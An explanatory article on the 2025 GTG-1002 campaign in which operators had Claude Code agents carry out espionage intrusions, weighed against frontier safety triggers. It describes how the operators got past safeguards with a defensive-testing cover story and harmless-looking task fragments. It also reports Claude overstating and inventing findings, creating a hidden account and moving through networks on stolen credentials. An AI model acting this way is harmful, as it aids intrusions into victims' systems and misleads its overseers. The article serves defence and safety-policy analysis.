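# The 2025 Claude Code espionage campaign and the unit of AI cyber hazard

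## Cyber operations, AI agents and hazard triggers

The 2025 Claude Code espionage campaign was a series of computer intrusions that Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude language models, detected in September 2025 and made public that November. Anthropic attributes them to a group backed by the Chinese state, which it labels GTG-1002. By its account, the group had Claude do most of the hands-on work against about 30 organisations, while people approved the main steps. The campaign matters for AI safety because several developers have promised extra safeguards once a model's hacking abilities become dangerous enough. Some of those promises depend on whether a model can carry out a whole cyber operation, from choosing a target to stealing data or causing damage. People took part in this campaign, so it is unclear whether those promises apply.

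### The stages of an intrusion

An intrusion consists of several tasks, most of which depend on the one before. Take an invented company, Marlow Pumps, with 400 employees and an unreleased valve. An intruder, Vera, wants the drawings. Working by hand, she goes through six stages:

1. Reconnaissance. Vera lists the Marlow computers that anyone can reach from the internet. One of them runs a portal where suppliers upload invoices.
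2. Finding a flaw. She probes the portal and discovers that it accepts any kind of file.
3. Exploiting the flaw. She uploads a file that makes the portal run her commands, which gives her a foothold on one machine.
4. Stealing credentials. On that machine she finds a settings file in which an administrator left a password.
5. Moving through the network. The administrator used the same password on the engineering department's file server, so Vera logs in there too.
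6. Taking data. She picks out the valve drawings from several thousand documents and copies them to a computer of her own.

Security specialists call such an ordered series an attack chain, or kill chain. The defence contractor Lockheed Martin drew up a well-known version with seven stages. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, starts from that version and calls a stage that holds an attacker up a "bottleneck". For example, an expert can take months to find a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. Vera faced no such bottleneck because Marlow is a soft target. A hardened target is a system with serious security measures, but the developers who use the phrase in their safety rules largely leave the exact standard open.

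Defenders also need a common vocabulary for what intruders do, and the usual one is ATT&CK, a public catalogue that the American non-profit MITRE maintains from observations of real attacks. Its two main levels are tactics, which are the intruder's immediate goals, and techniques, which are the methods for reaching them. For attacks on ordinary office networks, MITRE lists 15 tactics, including Reconnaissance, Credential Access, Lateral Movement (stage 5 above) and Exfiltration (the theft in stage 6). The October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) counts 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for such networks. Defenders would record Vera's break-in as a list of techniques: exploiting a public-facing application, finding credentials in a file and misusing a valid account.

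A list of techniques doesn't show how an attacker linked them. MITRE's summary of the GTG-1002 campaign mentions that the operators broke the attacks into small tasks for Claude Code, but the entry itself is a table of separate techniques. Three Anthropic employees found the same limit when they mapped a year of misuse onto ATT&CK. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. The median account used 16 techniques. GTG-1002 used 30, about as many as dozens of accounts rated medium risk and fewer than several rated low risk, yet it received the highest possible risk score, 100. Guru and colleagues say it scored so high because the group had the model link the techniques together and act on the results, a behaviour for which the version of ATT&CK used in the study had no entry.

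That score deserves some caution because Anthropic devised it, and one of its three components is how much the model contributed to the harm, so a campaign that relied heavily on the model was bound to score high. The campaign looked ordinary by its count of techniques, which does not depend on the score.

### Agents, Claude Code and scaffolding

A language model on its own produces text. Vera could ask one how to get past the portal, but she would have to follow the advice herself. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, using a software tool, reading the result and choosing its next action based on it. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* contrasts agents with workflows, in which a programmer fixes the order of the steps in advance. A workflow could run the same scan on a thousand companies. An agent that finds a password in a settings file can also try it on the file server,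 even though nobody planned that step.

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. It runs in a terminal, where a user types commands, and can do whatever the user could do from there. Anthropic's documentation, *How Claude Code works*, describes a cycle of gathering context, acting and checking the result, repeated until the task is complete. To repair a failing test, for example, Claude Code runs the test, reads the error, changes the code and runs the test again. An attacker could use the same cycle with little change, reading error messages from someone else's server instead.

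Users choose how often Claude Code asks for permission. In manual mode, it asks before it edits a file or runs a command. Other modes allow some of these actions without asking, and in the newer automatic mode a second program reviews most actions and blocks risky ones, so the user sees fewer prompts. Each prompt covers a single action, whereas at an approval point the whole operation waits for a person to permit the next stage, as when Vera reads a report on the portal's flaw and tells the agent to go ahead. Either kind of pause may reflect the user's preference, so neither proves that the model would have failed without it.

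Most serious uses of an agent, including criminal ones, involve scaffolding, which is the code and tools that people build around a model so that it can act and keep track of a long task. Claude Code is itself scaffolding, and its users can add more. Vera might write a small program that records every machine and password the agent finds, opens a fresh session for each target, and passes the findings of each stage to the session that handles the next. Splitting an operation into tasks, assigning them and passing on the results is called orchestration. A person can do it by hand, an ordinary program can do it by rule, or a model can do it. Anthropic describes an arrangement in which one central model breaks a job into parts, delegates them to other copies and combines the results. The model may therefore direct more or less of the same break-in, depending on who or what does the orchestration.

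The Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI applications to outside data and tools, handles the connections. Someone wraps a tool in a small program called a server, and any application that supports the standard can then use it. Anthropic introduced the protocol in late 2024 and gave it to a fund under the Linux Foundation a year later. By then there were more than 10,000 active public servers, according to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025). If Vera puts a network scanner and a password tester behind such servers, the agent can run both and read their output directly. The scanner finds the same things as before, but Vera no longer has to copy its output into a chat window and type the model's suggestions back into the scanner. That work is slow enough to limit how many companies she can attack in a week.

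### How a hazard trigger works

In a frontier safety framework, a developer of highly capable AI models states which abilities it considers dangerous, how it will test for them and what it will do if it finds them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with such frameworks. These frameworks all set capability levels at which new precautions become necessary. A hazard trigger is a capability level, set by a developer or by law, at which a model requires extra safeguards.

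OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) illustrates the sequence. OpenAI first describes how a capability could lead to severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It then sets two levels of the capability, High and Critical, and tests its models against them during development and before release. An internal group of company leaders reviews the results and recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. A model at the High level needs adequate protection against misuse before OpenAI releases it. A model at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate ones.

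This text dates from April 2025. OpenAI told reporters in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The old wording was still in use that month, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The company based that judgement on internal tests and expert assessments.

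The Astra case shows that a trigger depends on what a model can do, regardless of whether anyone has misused it or how much was stolen. Marlow's loss of some valve drawings falls far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but the break-in could still be evidence that a model has a capability that would lead to such harm in other hands or against other targets. A real campaign is evidence in the same way, but it is harder to interpret because investigators cannot rerun it without the human helper, as evaluators can with a test.

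### Three units of hazard

Every trigger has to count something, and the thing it counts is its unit of hazard. There are three main candidates.

The smallest unit is the component skill, the ability to do one stage or task of an operation, such as finding the flaw in Marlow's portal. Evaluators often measure such skills with capture-the-flag exercises, self-contained puzzles in which the solver breaks into a small system to retrieve a hidden string of text. A larger unit is a whole operation that the model carries out alone. The natural test for this is a cyber range, a simulated network in which the model has to get from one stage to the next. A full-operation trigger is one whose wording refers to carrying out a whole operation.

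The remaining candidate is uplift, how much more a person can do with the model than without it. Studies measure it by comparing people who do a task with the model and people who do it without. Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish capability uplift, which lets people attempt attacks that were beyond their skill, from throughput uplift, which lets them attack faster or on a larger scale. They think the main danger of AI in this field is a sharp drop in the cost of attack stages that used to need scarce expertise. Such a drop can matter a great deal even if people stay in charge throughout.

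Now suppose Vera breaks into Marlow with an agent. She names the company and supplies the tools. The agent maps the network and reports the flaw in the portal. She reads the report and approves an attack. The agent writes the file, gets in and finds the password, and she allows it to try the password elsewhere. It reaches the file server and sorts the documents, and she then chooses which drawings to take. The agent has carried out nearly every technical step, and Vera has spent perhaps twenty minutes on the job.

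If the test is whether the agent showed the component skills, the break-in clearly meets it. The agent found a flaw, exploited it and used a stolen password, and Vera's approvals do not change that. It is less clear whether the tasks were hard enough, because a portal that accepts any file is a poor test of skill and a trigger may require success against better defences.

If the unit is the whole operation, the result depends on what Vera's decisions contributed. On a literal reading, the model did not complete the operation alone, because the operation stopped and waited for her. But if she would have approved anything the agent proposed, removing the stops would have changed nothing. If instead the agent had proposed three attacks, two of them hopeless, and she picked the one that worked, her judgement was part of the capability. Knowing that a person approved each stage is not enough to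 distinguish these cases.

Uplift depends on what Vera could have done without the agent. If she is a novice who could never have got past the portal, the agent has given her a new ability. If she is an experienced intruder who might have done the job alone in two weeks, the agent has saved her time, and the uplift is large only if she uses that time to attack thirty companies. If she would have finished in an afternoon anyway, the uplift is close to zero. The agent's actions are the same in all three cases, so an uplift trigger needs a baseline estimate of what the person would have done without the model, which the record of an attack rarely includes.

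These gaps can be wide. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model succeeds 95 per cent of the time at each of five stages and only 20 per cent of the time at the remaining one, exploiting the flaw. If the stages are independent and the model gets one attempt at each, it completes the operation with probability 0.95⁵ × 0.20, or about 15 per cent. If Vera takes over the weak stage and never fails at it, she and the model succeed with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent. Testing the model's skills separately would show a strong model with one weakness, and testing it unaided on whole operations would show that it usually fails, but neither test would show how often it succeeds with a competent partner.

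Developers have not settled on one unit of hazard. OpenAI's High level for biological weapons is based on uplift, and depends on whether a model gives a novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Its High level for cyber includes end-to-end automation of operations, which is closer to the model acting alone. A forum post on the revised framework, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected to this emphasis on automation because AI might "massively boost humans" well before it automates their work. The objection is strong if the boosted humans can do as much damage as the automated system would. That is partly a factual question, and a real campaign offers some evidence on it.

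As Anthropic describes it, GTG-1002's campaign resembles the second break-in at Marlow more than the first. The model did most of the steps and linked many of them, while people broke the attacks into tasks and approved the main stages. Did the campaign meet the trigger?

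## What Anthropic reported about the campaign

Nearly all public information about GTG-1002 comes from Anthropic. Its main account is the 13-page report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published on 13 November 2025 with a shorter post of the same title. Anthropic staff added details in interviews and in testimony to Congress, and three of them discussed the case again in June 2026. Anthropic says it sees only how people use Claude, so these accounts leave out whatever the group did by hand or with other tools, unless it left a trace in Claude's records. Some security specialists have criticised Anthropic for publishing too little evidence.

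### Detection, investigation and publication

Anthropic's automated checks for misuse of Claude include classifiers, which flag suspicious activity, and YARA rules, which describe patterns found in malicious files. In mid-September 2025 one of these checks prompted an investigation by human analysts. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous capabilities, told Congress that this was within two weeks of the group's first confirmed offensive activity. His testimony is in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), the printed record of a joint hearing. If he is right, the confirmed attacks began around the start of September at the earliest, although the group must have spent some time before that preparing its tools.

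Representative Seth Magaziner asked Graham why detection had taken two weeks. Graham answered that the group had put a lot of effort into hiding where its traffic came from and what the work was for. In the report, Anthropic says it eventually detected the activity because it was sustained.

The investigation took another ten days. Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities. The group had split its work across many accounts, each using separate instances of the model, so some accounts may have stayed active while analysts were still looking for them. Anthropic did not report how many accounts there were or when the last attack took place.

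Anthropic made the campaign public about two months after detecting it. On 26 November, leading Republicans on the House Committee on Homeland Security wrote to Anthropic, Google and the encryption company Quantum Xchange to ask for testimony. The hearing took place on 17 December. The headline of the committee's announcement, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), includes the words "Partially Autonomous". Anthropic had made a stronger claim in its report, that the campaign was the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale".

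### Targets and successful intrusions

The group targeted roughly 30 organisations in several countries: large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic has not named them. Graham described them to the committee as foreign governments and global companies, and said most of the attempts had failed.

Anthropic reported that its investigators had confirmed "a handful of successful intrusions". The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic’s AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025), published on the day of the announcement, put the number at up to four, or about 13 per cent of the targets, and reported that the hackers stole sensitive information in some of these cases. Anthropic told the newspaper that the US government was not among the victims, but would not say whether any part of it had been a target. Some coverage confused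 targets with victims. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* says the group breached at least 30 organisations, but Anthropic gives that figure only for attempts.

Anthropic puts more weight on who the victims were than on the number of intrusions, which was only four. It says this was the first documented case of an AI agent gaining access to confirmed high-value intelligence targets, including major technology companies and government agencies. In a June 2026 analysis, Guru and colleagues added that the victims included critical infrastructure, meaning services a country depends on, such as power or water.

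Anthropic reported less about losses. It mentions passwords, system configurations, proprietary information and "sensitive operational data", but does not say how much the group took or quantify the damage. That makes it difficult to compare the harm with the very large losses that developers such as OpenAI have in mind when they write their triggers.

### The framework and its tools

Before attacking anyone, the group built what Anthropic calls an attack framework, the software that connected Claude Code to its hacking tools. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told CyberScoop that this was the hardest part of the system to build and took the most human labour. Once it existed, an operator could start an attack by entering a target and clicking a button.

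The framework tracked each attack's progress, moved it from one phase to the next and combined the results of many sessions. Claude divided the attacks into tasks, such as scanning for flaws or testing a stolen password, which other instances of Claude, called sub-agents, carried out. Anthropic uses the word "orchestration" for both Claude's part and the framework's own logic, so it is unclear which of them determined the next step in a given case. The operators got Claude to take part by presenting the work as legitimate defensive testing and handing it over in pieces that looked harmless on their own.

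The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source programs that professional security testers also use, including network scanners, password crackers and software for attacking databases. It wrote little malware of its own. It put its programming effort into Model Context Protocol servers, which let Claude run commands on a remote machine, operate a web browser, analyse code and check whether an attack had worked. Guru and colleagues later disclosed that Claude Code ran on a machine with Kali Linux, a version of Linux made for security testing, and that the open-source tools were connected to Claude Code as servers. They also found that the group's 30 techniques covered 13 of the 14 tactics in the then-current version of ATT&CK.

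Graham told the committee that the campaign produced no fundamentally new attack techniques. Anthropic argues in its report that this makes the case more worrying, because a group that needs only free tools and a good way of linking them is easier to imitate than one with secret tools. It concludes that less experienced and less well-funded groups may now be able to mount attacks on this scale. Klein's remark about the framework weakens that conclusion somewhat. If the linking software was the hard part and took skilled people to build, a less experienced group would need to get it from someone else. But software is easy to copy, so this obstacle may not last long once a good framework is circulating.

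### The six phases

Anthropic divides the work into six phases. Unlike the six stages of Vera's break-in at Marlow Pumps, they start with choosing a target, end with documentation, and combine stealing credentials and moving through the network into one phase. The group ran several of these sequences at once, and Claude kept its findings on each target separate. Anthropic describes the framework's role mostly for the operation as a whole, so its account of each phase is clearer about what Claude and the operators did than about what the software between them did.

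People did most of phase 1, the start of an attack. An operator entered a target, and the framework then set Claude to work on several targets in parallel. Anthropic describes Claude's direct involvement in this phase as minimal. Its shorter post also counts building the framework as part of phase 1, which would make this the most demanding phase for the people involved. Anthropic mentions no separate approval point, and none was needed because entering the target already gave permission to begin.

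In phase 2, reconnaissance, Claude worked with almost no direction. Using a browser and other tools provided by the framework, it listed the target's systems, studied how they authenticated users and noted possible weaknesses. Against some targets it catalogued hundreds of services. In one of the successful intrusions it also mapped the internal network and identified the most valuable systems, including databases. An intruder can rarely do that before getting inside, so the phases evidently overlapped. Claude then summarised its findings for an operator. Klein told CyberScoop that Claude did not test the target until a person had reviewed the list.

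Phase 3 covered finding a flaw and checking that the group could use it. In Anthropic's example, Claude scans the target, finds a flaw of a well-known type, researches how to exploit it, writes code to do so, confirms that the code works and reports to the operator. The framework lets Claude run the test and receive confirmation. The operator reads the report and approves the attack. Claude then uses the code to get in and begins exploring the network. Claude's work takes one to four hours and the operator's takes two to ten minutes.

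Claude had already tested the flaw against the target's systems before it asked for approval, so the operator was deciding whether to use a proven way in. Anthropic says phase 3 required human authorisation only at this point. Klein's review after reconnaissance would be an earlier checkpoint, but Anthropic's report does not make clear whether it was a separate decision or the same one described loosely.

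Phase 4 began once the operators authorised it. Claude collected credentials from the systems it had reached and tried them on others, including databases and internal services. It worked out by itself which credentials opened which systems and how much access each one gave, and used this to choose where to go next. Guru and colleagues found that only 54 of the 832 banned accounts they studied had used Claude for such lateral movement, and those accounts had higher risk scores on average than the rest.

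Anthropic is less consistent about what the operators approved in phase 4. In its general description of the campaign, the operators authorised the use of stolen credentials to move through a network. In its description of the phase itself, they only reviewed the credentials and authorised access to "particularly sensitive systems". Under the second version, Claude could move between ordinary machines without approval, which is much more freedom than the first version implies.

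According to Anthropic, Claude had the most autonomy in phase 5, data collection. At one technology company, the operators told it to search databases and other systems independently, extract data, identify proprietary information and sort what it found by intelligence value. In the report's example of such a job, Claude logs in to a database with stolen credentials, copies account details, finds the accounts with the most privileges and creates a hidden account so the group can return. It then downloads the results, sorts them and writes a summary. This takes two to six hours, and an operator then spends five to twenty minutes reviewing the summary and approving what to exfiltrate.

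Claude had already created the hidden account and gathered the data before the operator looked. MITRE classifies the gathering as preparation for the theft, so on its reading the operator still decided what left the victim's network. But that decision came late and covered only the data. Nothing in the example suggests that anyone approved the hidden account.

Phase 6 was documentation, though Claude produced it throughout the attack. It kept files on the services it had discovered, the credentials and data it had taken, the methods it had used and the progress of each intrusion. These files let one operator take over from another and let an interrupted attack resume where it had stopped. Claude also kept track of operations that lasted several days, so nobody had to reconstruct what had happened. Anthropic mentions no approval in this phase.

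The documentation may also have helped the group hand over lasting access to additional teams, which Anthropic says evidence "suggests" it did after collecting intelligence from the first intrusions. Anthropic does not describe that evidence or say what those teams did and whether they used AI. If the handover took place, Anthropic saw only the start of some longer operations. Banning the group's Claude accounts would not have removed an intruder who already had access to a victim's network, which is one reason it was important to notify victims.

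Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work independently across all phases, though what this figure means depends on what counts as work. It names three main decisions left to people: whether to move from reconnaissance to exploitation, whether to use stolen credentials to go further into a network, and how much data to take and keep. The shorter post gives an estimate of "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" for each attack but does not list them. Graham gave the committee a preliminary estimate that one operator with Claude could do the work of a team of ten.

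### Claude's false findings

According to Anthropic, Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data. It reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Klein told The Wall Street Journal that it might also report access to an internal system it had never entered.

Anthropic's accounts differ on how often Claude made false claims. Anthropic wrote in its shorter post that Claude "occasionally" invented credentials, whereas Graham told Congress that the models "frequently hallucinated", meaning that they presented false statements as true. Neither account gives a rate. The rate matters because if one claim in three was false, rather than one in fifty, the operators could hardly have let Claude run for hours between checks without wasting much of its work.

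The errors slowed the group down, since the operators had to verify the results Claude claimed. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks. An agent could catch some errors on its own, such as a password that doesn't work, by reading the error message when the login fails. Mistaking a public document for a secret one is harder to detect, because no system returns an error and somebody has to know what is already public.

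The errors also help explain why people were involved at all. Klein said that Claude's habit of exaggerating its access was "what required the human review". The examples he gave of operators' replies ranged from simple permission to continue to "Oh, that doesn't look right, Claude, are you sure?" An operator who writes that is correcting the work as well as authorising it, so at least some of the review was probably necessary for the attacks to succeed. But an espionage group might well reserve the choice of which data to keep for its own officers, even if the model never made a mistake.

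### Anthropic's response

Besides banning the accounts, Anthropic improved the classifiers that look for cyber misuse and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks early. It also started work on better ways to investigate operations spread over many accounts. Its analysts used Claude extensively to go through the data from the investigation. Anthropic says it has built what it learned about the attack pattern into its policies on cyber harm, but it does not say in the report whether the case changed its view of how dangerous its models are.

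Anthropic shared technical indicators with outside partners, including other AI developers with which it has agreements to share threat information. Indicators are traces, such as network addresses or file names, that help defenders recognise an intruder. Anthropic did not publish them, and Klein told CyberScoop that the company was sharing them "within private circles" and did not want to give them to the general public. Partners could therefore use the indicators to search their own systems for the group, but most defenders and outside researchers could not.

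Anthropic's classifiers and rules caught the campaign only after the attacks were under way, and its work on detection continued into 2026. Guru and colleagues report that the company has since added safeguards to its most capable models that block prohibited activity, such as large-scale data theft, as a user requests it. They also say it is developing ways to recognise the behaviour that set GTG-1002 apart, including long chains of actions a model carries out through Model Context Protocol servers.

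Anthropic also argues in the report that it should keep developing and releasing models that people can misuse like this, because defenders need the same abilities to find and stop such attacks. This argument concerns the balance between attackers and defenders, and it does not settle how much access to those abilities an anonymous customer should have.

### The speed, the attribution and the model version

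Anthropic's shorter post originally gave the attack's speed as "thousands of requests per second". On 14 November, a day after publication, Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests at the peak, often several per second. The full report already had the lower rate, so for a day the rates in the two texts differed by a factor of several hundred or more.

Anthropic treats the speed as proof that an autonomous model was at work and not a person asking a chatbot for advice. That argument still holds after the correction, since nobody can read and type several requests a second. But an ordinary script can send requests that fast too, so the rate is better evidence of automation than of good judgement by the model. Evidence of judgement has to come from what Claude did with the results, such as sorting stolen data by value.

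The two texts also word the attribution to China differently. The full report states without qualification that a Chinese state-sponsored group conducted the operation. The shorter post is more careful and says that Anthropic assesses this "with high confidence", a phrase Graham also used in his testimony. He cited the network the group used to hide its traffic, the similarity between its targets and known targets of Chinese operations, and activity that matched Chinese working hours, lunch breaks and national holidays. MITRE is a little more cautious and describes the group as having a "likely China nexus".

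Neither Anthropic's report nor Graham's prepared statement specifies which version of Claude the group used. The report refers only to Claude and Claude Code, a program that can run on different models, and Anthropic offers several of unequal ability at any one time. Without the version, outsiders cannot look up how the model had scored on Anthropic's cyber tests before GTG-1002 used it, or check whether those tests had given any warning.

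## How well the account is supported

Outsiders cannot check most of what Anthropic published about GTG-1002, but some parts of the account are much better supported than others. Anthropic could read some facts directly in its own records but had to estimate others, such as how much of the work Claude did. Whether an intrusion succeeded and how much it harmed the victim depend on events inside networks that Anthropic doesn't control.

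### What Anthropic could see

Claude Code runs on the user's computer, but the model runs on remote servers, so every instruction and every command's result passes through those servers. If Vera used Claude Code against Marlow Pumps, the records would include her description of the job, the file Claude wrote for the supplier portal, and the portal's response. They would not include anything she did in another window.

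Anthropic is well placed to know that someone aimed Claude at about 30 organisations, and that Claude scanned systems, wrote attack code and tried stolen passwords. It could also catch Claude's false claims, for instance when Claude said a password worked just after the login had failed. These points could be wrong only if Anthropic invented its evidence or badly misread it. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reports that some researchers called the account "made up". Graham repeated the account's main points under oath to the House Committee on Homeland Security in December 2025, which makes invention unlikely, though an honest misreading remains possible.

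The estimate that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work is less well supported. Anthropic says the operation's tempo, request volume and pattern of activity confirm it. These can show that software was issuing the commands, but they don't establish a percentage. Anthropic also points out that far more data went into Claude than text came out, and takes this to mean that Claude was analysing stolen information rather than explaining things to a person. But someone who pastes long documents into a chatbot and asks for a summary produces the same imbalance, so it is poor evidence that Claude was working alone.

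It is also unclear what the percentage is a percentage of. Anthropic's report applies it to "tactical work" and puts the human share at 10 to 20 per cent of "total effort". Graham applied it to the campaign's tasks in his written statement, and to work that people previously had to do in his opening remarks. These are different quantities. Measured by time, the operators' share in the report's two worked examples is between about 1 and 14 per cent, depending on which ends of the time ranges one uses. Anthropic was therefore probably counting something other than hours, or including work that the examples leave out.

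Anthropic's records omit what the operators did without Claude, so an estimate made from them would tend to overstate Claude's share, whatever Anthropic counted. If Vera spent two days studying Marlow by hand before she opened Claude Code, the estimate would miss those two days. The bias is smaller if the figure covers only the hands-on steps after an operator had entered a target, which is the most natural reading of "tactical".

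Claude's reports of successful intrusions are weak evidence, because it sometimes claimed access it didn't have. Anthropic says its investigators validated a handful of intrusions but doesn't say how. They could have examined the data that came back from the target, or heard from the organisations that Anthropic notified. Only the victims could establish how far an intruder got and whether the access continued after the campaign.

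Ranked from best to worst supported, the main claims look like this:

| Claim | How Anthropic could know | Support | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group aimed Claude at about 30 organisations | Instructions and commands in its records | Strong | Anthropic may have missed some accounts |
| Claude wrote attack code, tried passwords and sorted data | Commands and their results | Strong | No published extracts |
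| Claude made false claims | Comparing the claims with the results | Strong | No rate |
| People approved the main steps | Operators' messages to Claude | Fairly strong | Anthropic's versions differ on what they approved |
| A handful of intrusions succeeded | Returned data, perhaps victims' replies | Moderate | No named victim, no stated method |
| The Chinese state was behind it | Network traces, targets, working hours | Moderate | Anthropic has not published the traces |
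| Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work | Estimate from tempo, volume and patterns | Weak as a number, fairly strong as "most of the steps" | No definition of the whole |
| One operator did the work of a team of ten | Preliminary estimate | Weak | No stated method |
| Other teams took over the access | Unspecified evidence that "suggests" it | Weak | Outside Anthropic's view |

### The missing indicators

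BleepingComputer traced much of the scepticism to the absence of published indicators. Kevin Beaumont, an independent security researcher, wrote on Mastodon that the omission suggested Anthropic did not want to be called out. On 16 November 2025 an offensive-security specialist who goes by djnn listed what a threat report normally contains, including domain names, fingerprints of malicious files, a mapping onto ATT&CK and details of the group's tools. Djnn found none of these in Anthropic's report, according to The Stack, a technology news site. BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical information and received no answer.

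Other companies do publish indicators of compromise. The Stack pointed to the security firm Volexity, which released some in October 2025 along with its own claim that a group with suspected links to China was using language models.

Sharing the indicators privately, as Anthropic did, has an advantage, since a group that reads a public list of its traces knows which ones to change. The June 2026 analysis by Guru and colleagues later supplied some of what djnn had asked for, including a count of ATT&CK techniques and a few details of the group's set-up. It contained no network addresses or file fingerprints that an outsider could use to check the account.

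Beaumont also thought the attacks would probably have no operational impact on defenders, because existing detection already works on open-source tools. If he is right, defenders lost little when Anthropic kept the indicators private. Outsiders still lost a way to check whether the campaign happened as Anthropic described.

Even so, indicators would settle less than the critics implied. A list of addresses could help a company discover that GTG-1002 had attacked it, but it would not show whether Claude or a person had chosen the next step. An outsider would need time-stamped records of instructions, commands and approvals to determine that, and Anthropic published only two worked examples with rough durations. It could let an independent reviewer read the fuller records in confidence, which would answer the critics on the most important point without revealing anything to the attackers.

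### The attribution to China

Anthropic's November report gave no basis for the attribution. Mike Bell, founder of the security company Suzu Labs, pointed this out within a day. In SC Media's *Anthropic’s AI disclosure*, he also noted that no government intelligence agency had publicly backed the claim. He said Anthropic should explain its method, but he didn't conclude that it was wrong.

The grounds Graham gave in December vary in strength. The network that hid the group's traffic could be strong evidence, but outsiders cannot assess it. The choice of targets rules out few suspects, since many governments would like to spy on technology companies and other governments. Working hours that match China's also match those of Taiwan, Singapore and the Philippines, and an intruder can keep false hours on purpose.

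Chinese national holidays are a more specific clue, but Graham dated the confirmed attacks and the investigation to September 2025. China had no national public holiday between early June and 1 October that year. The evidence must therefore come from a longer period of activity, which Graham did not describe.

China has denied responsibility, but a government accused of espionage would do so whether or not it was guilty, so the denial is weak evidence either way. The security researcher known as the Grugq raised a better objection, quoted in The Stack, when he asked why China's hackers would need an American model if China is doing so well in AI. Graham answered that Claude was among the best models available and that American export controls had kept China short of the chips needed to match it. Spies may also simply use whatever works.

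### Commercial and political motives

Daniel Card, a cybersecurity researcher, dismissed the report as "marketing guff". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Senator Chris Murphy, who had reacted to the news, that he was being played by people seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour their own companies. LeCun accused Anthropic of frightening the public with dubious studies so that regulators would drive open-source models out of existence.

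The general suspicion has some basis. Anthropic sells Claude, and a story in which Claude does the work of a hacking team advertises the product even as it alarms people. Anthropic also used the case to support policies it already favoured. Graham asked Congress to put the government's AI testing centre on a permanent legal footing, improve the sharing of threat intelligence and keep advanced chips away from China. He argued that Anthropic could catch the group because it had been forced to use an American model, an argument that depends heavily on the attribution. LeCun's specific charge was that Anthropic wanted limits on open-source models, but Graham did not ask for any. LeCun also had an interest, since Meta had released models openly.

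The Stack also recalled that in 2024 Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's chief information security officer, claimed that the company's Opus model could find complex security flaws with "trivial prompting". The researcher Sean Heelan pointed out that the model appeared to have invented both the flaw and the repair. Clinton replied that he had written the post for a broad, non-expert audience. That history is a good reason to discount the superlatives and round numbers in the 2025 report.

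A motive to exaggerate doesn't show which claims are exaggerated, though, and several of Anthropic's claims were unflattering. It admitted that a customer had got past its safeguards with a cover story, that most of the attacks had failed and that Claude had made things up. These are among the details that outsiders found most believable. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Seun Ajao, who teaches data science and AI at Manchester Metropolitan University, suspected overstatement but said some details seemed believable: the splitting of tasks to get past safeguards, the need to correct false findings and the small number of victims.

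### Familiar tools and the claim of autonomy

Beaumont's other complaint was that the attackers "aren't inventing something new". Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reported that many researchers compared AI with Metasploit and SEToolkit, which are decades-old hacking programs. By this argument, those programs were useful to attackers but did not make attacks much more severe.

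Anthropic agrees that the techniques were old, so the dispute is about whether linking them together matters. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and New York University, told Live Science that the attacks were trivial and that the worrying part was how much of the orchestration the AI had done. Metasploit can give Vera a ready-made exploit for a known flaw, but she still has to read the results and decide what to try next. The comparison with Metasploit fails if Claude made those decisions for GTG-1002, but it is much better if the group's framework made most of them by fixed rules.

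Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get what they want from these models "90% of the time" while other users put up with flattery, refusals and nonsense. He seems to misread Anthropic's figure of 80 to 90 per cent, which is the share of the work that Claude did. The attackers also got plenty of nonsense, and they avoided refusals by deceiving Claude.

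Still, Tentler's doubt deserves some weight. People who used these tools professionally had not seen them run long chains of tasks with so little help, and their experience is evidence about what was feasible in 2025. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* mentioned Hexstrike, an existing package that lets AI agents operate more than 150 security tools but still needs a good deal of human intervention and expertise. Such packages make the group's set-up easy to believe, but Anthropic's phrase "minimal human oversight" is harder to accept when they need that much help.

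Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, called the campaign "a hybrid model" and doubted the 90 per cent figure, because linking complex stages without human checks remains difficult. She described Claude mapping networks, looking for flaws, writing exploits and collecting credentials while people supervised the critical decisions. Anthropic describes something very close to this in the body of its report, so much of her disagreement is with the headline claim.

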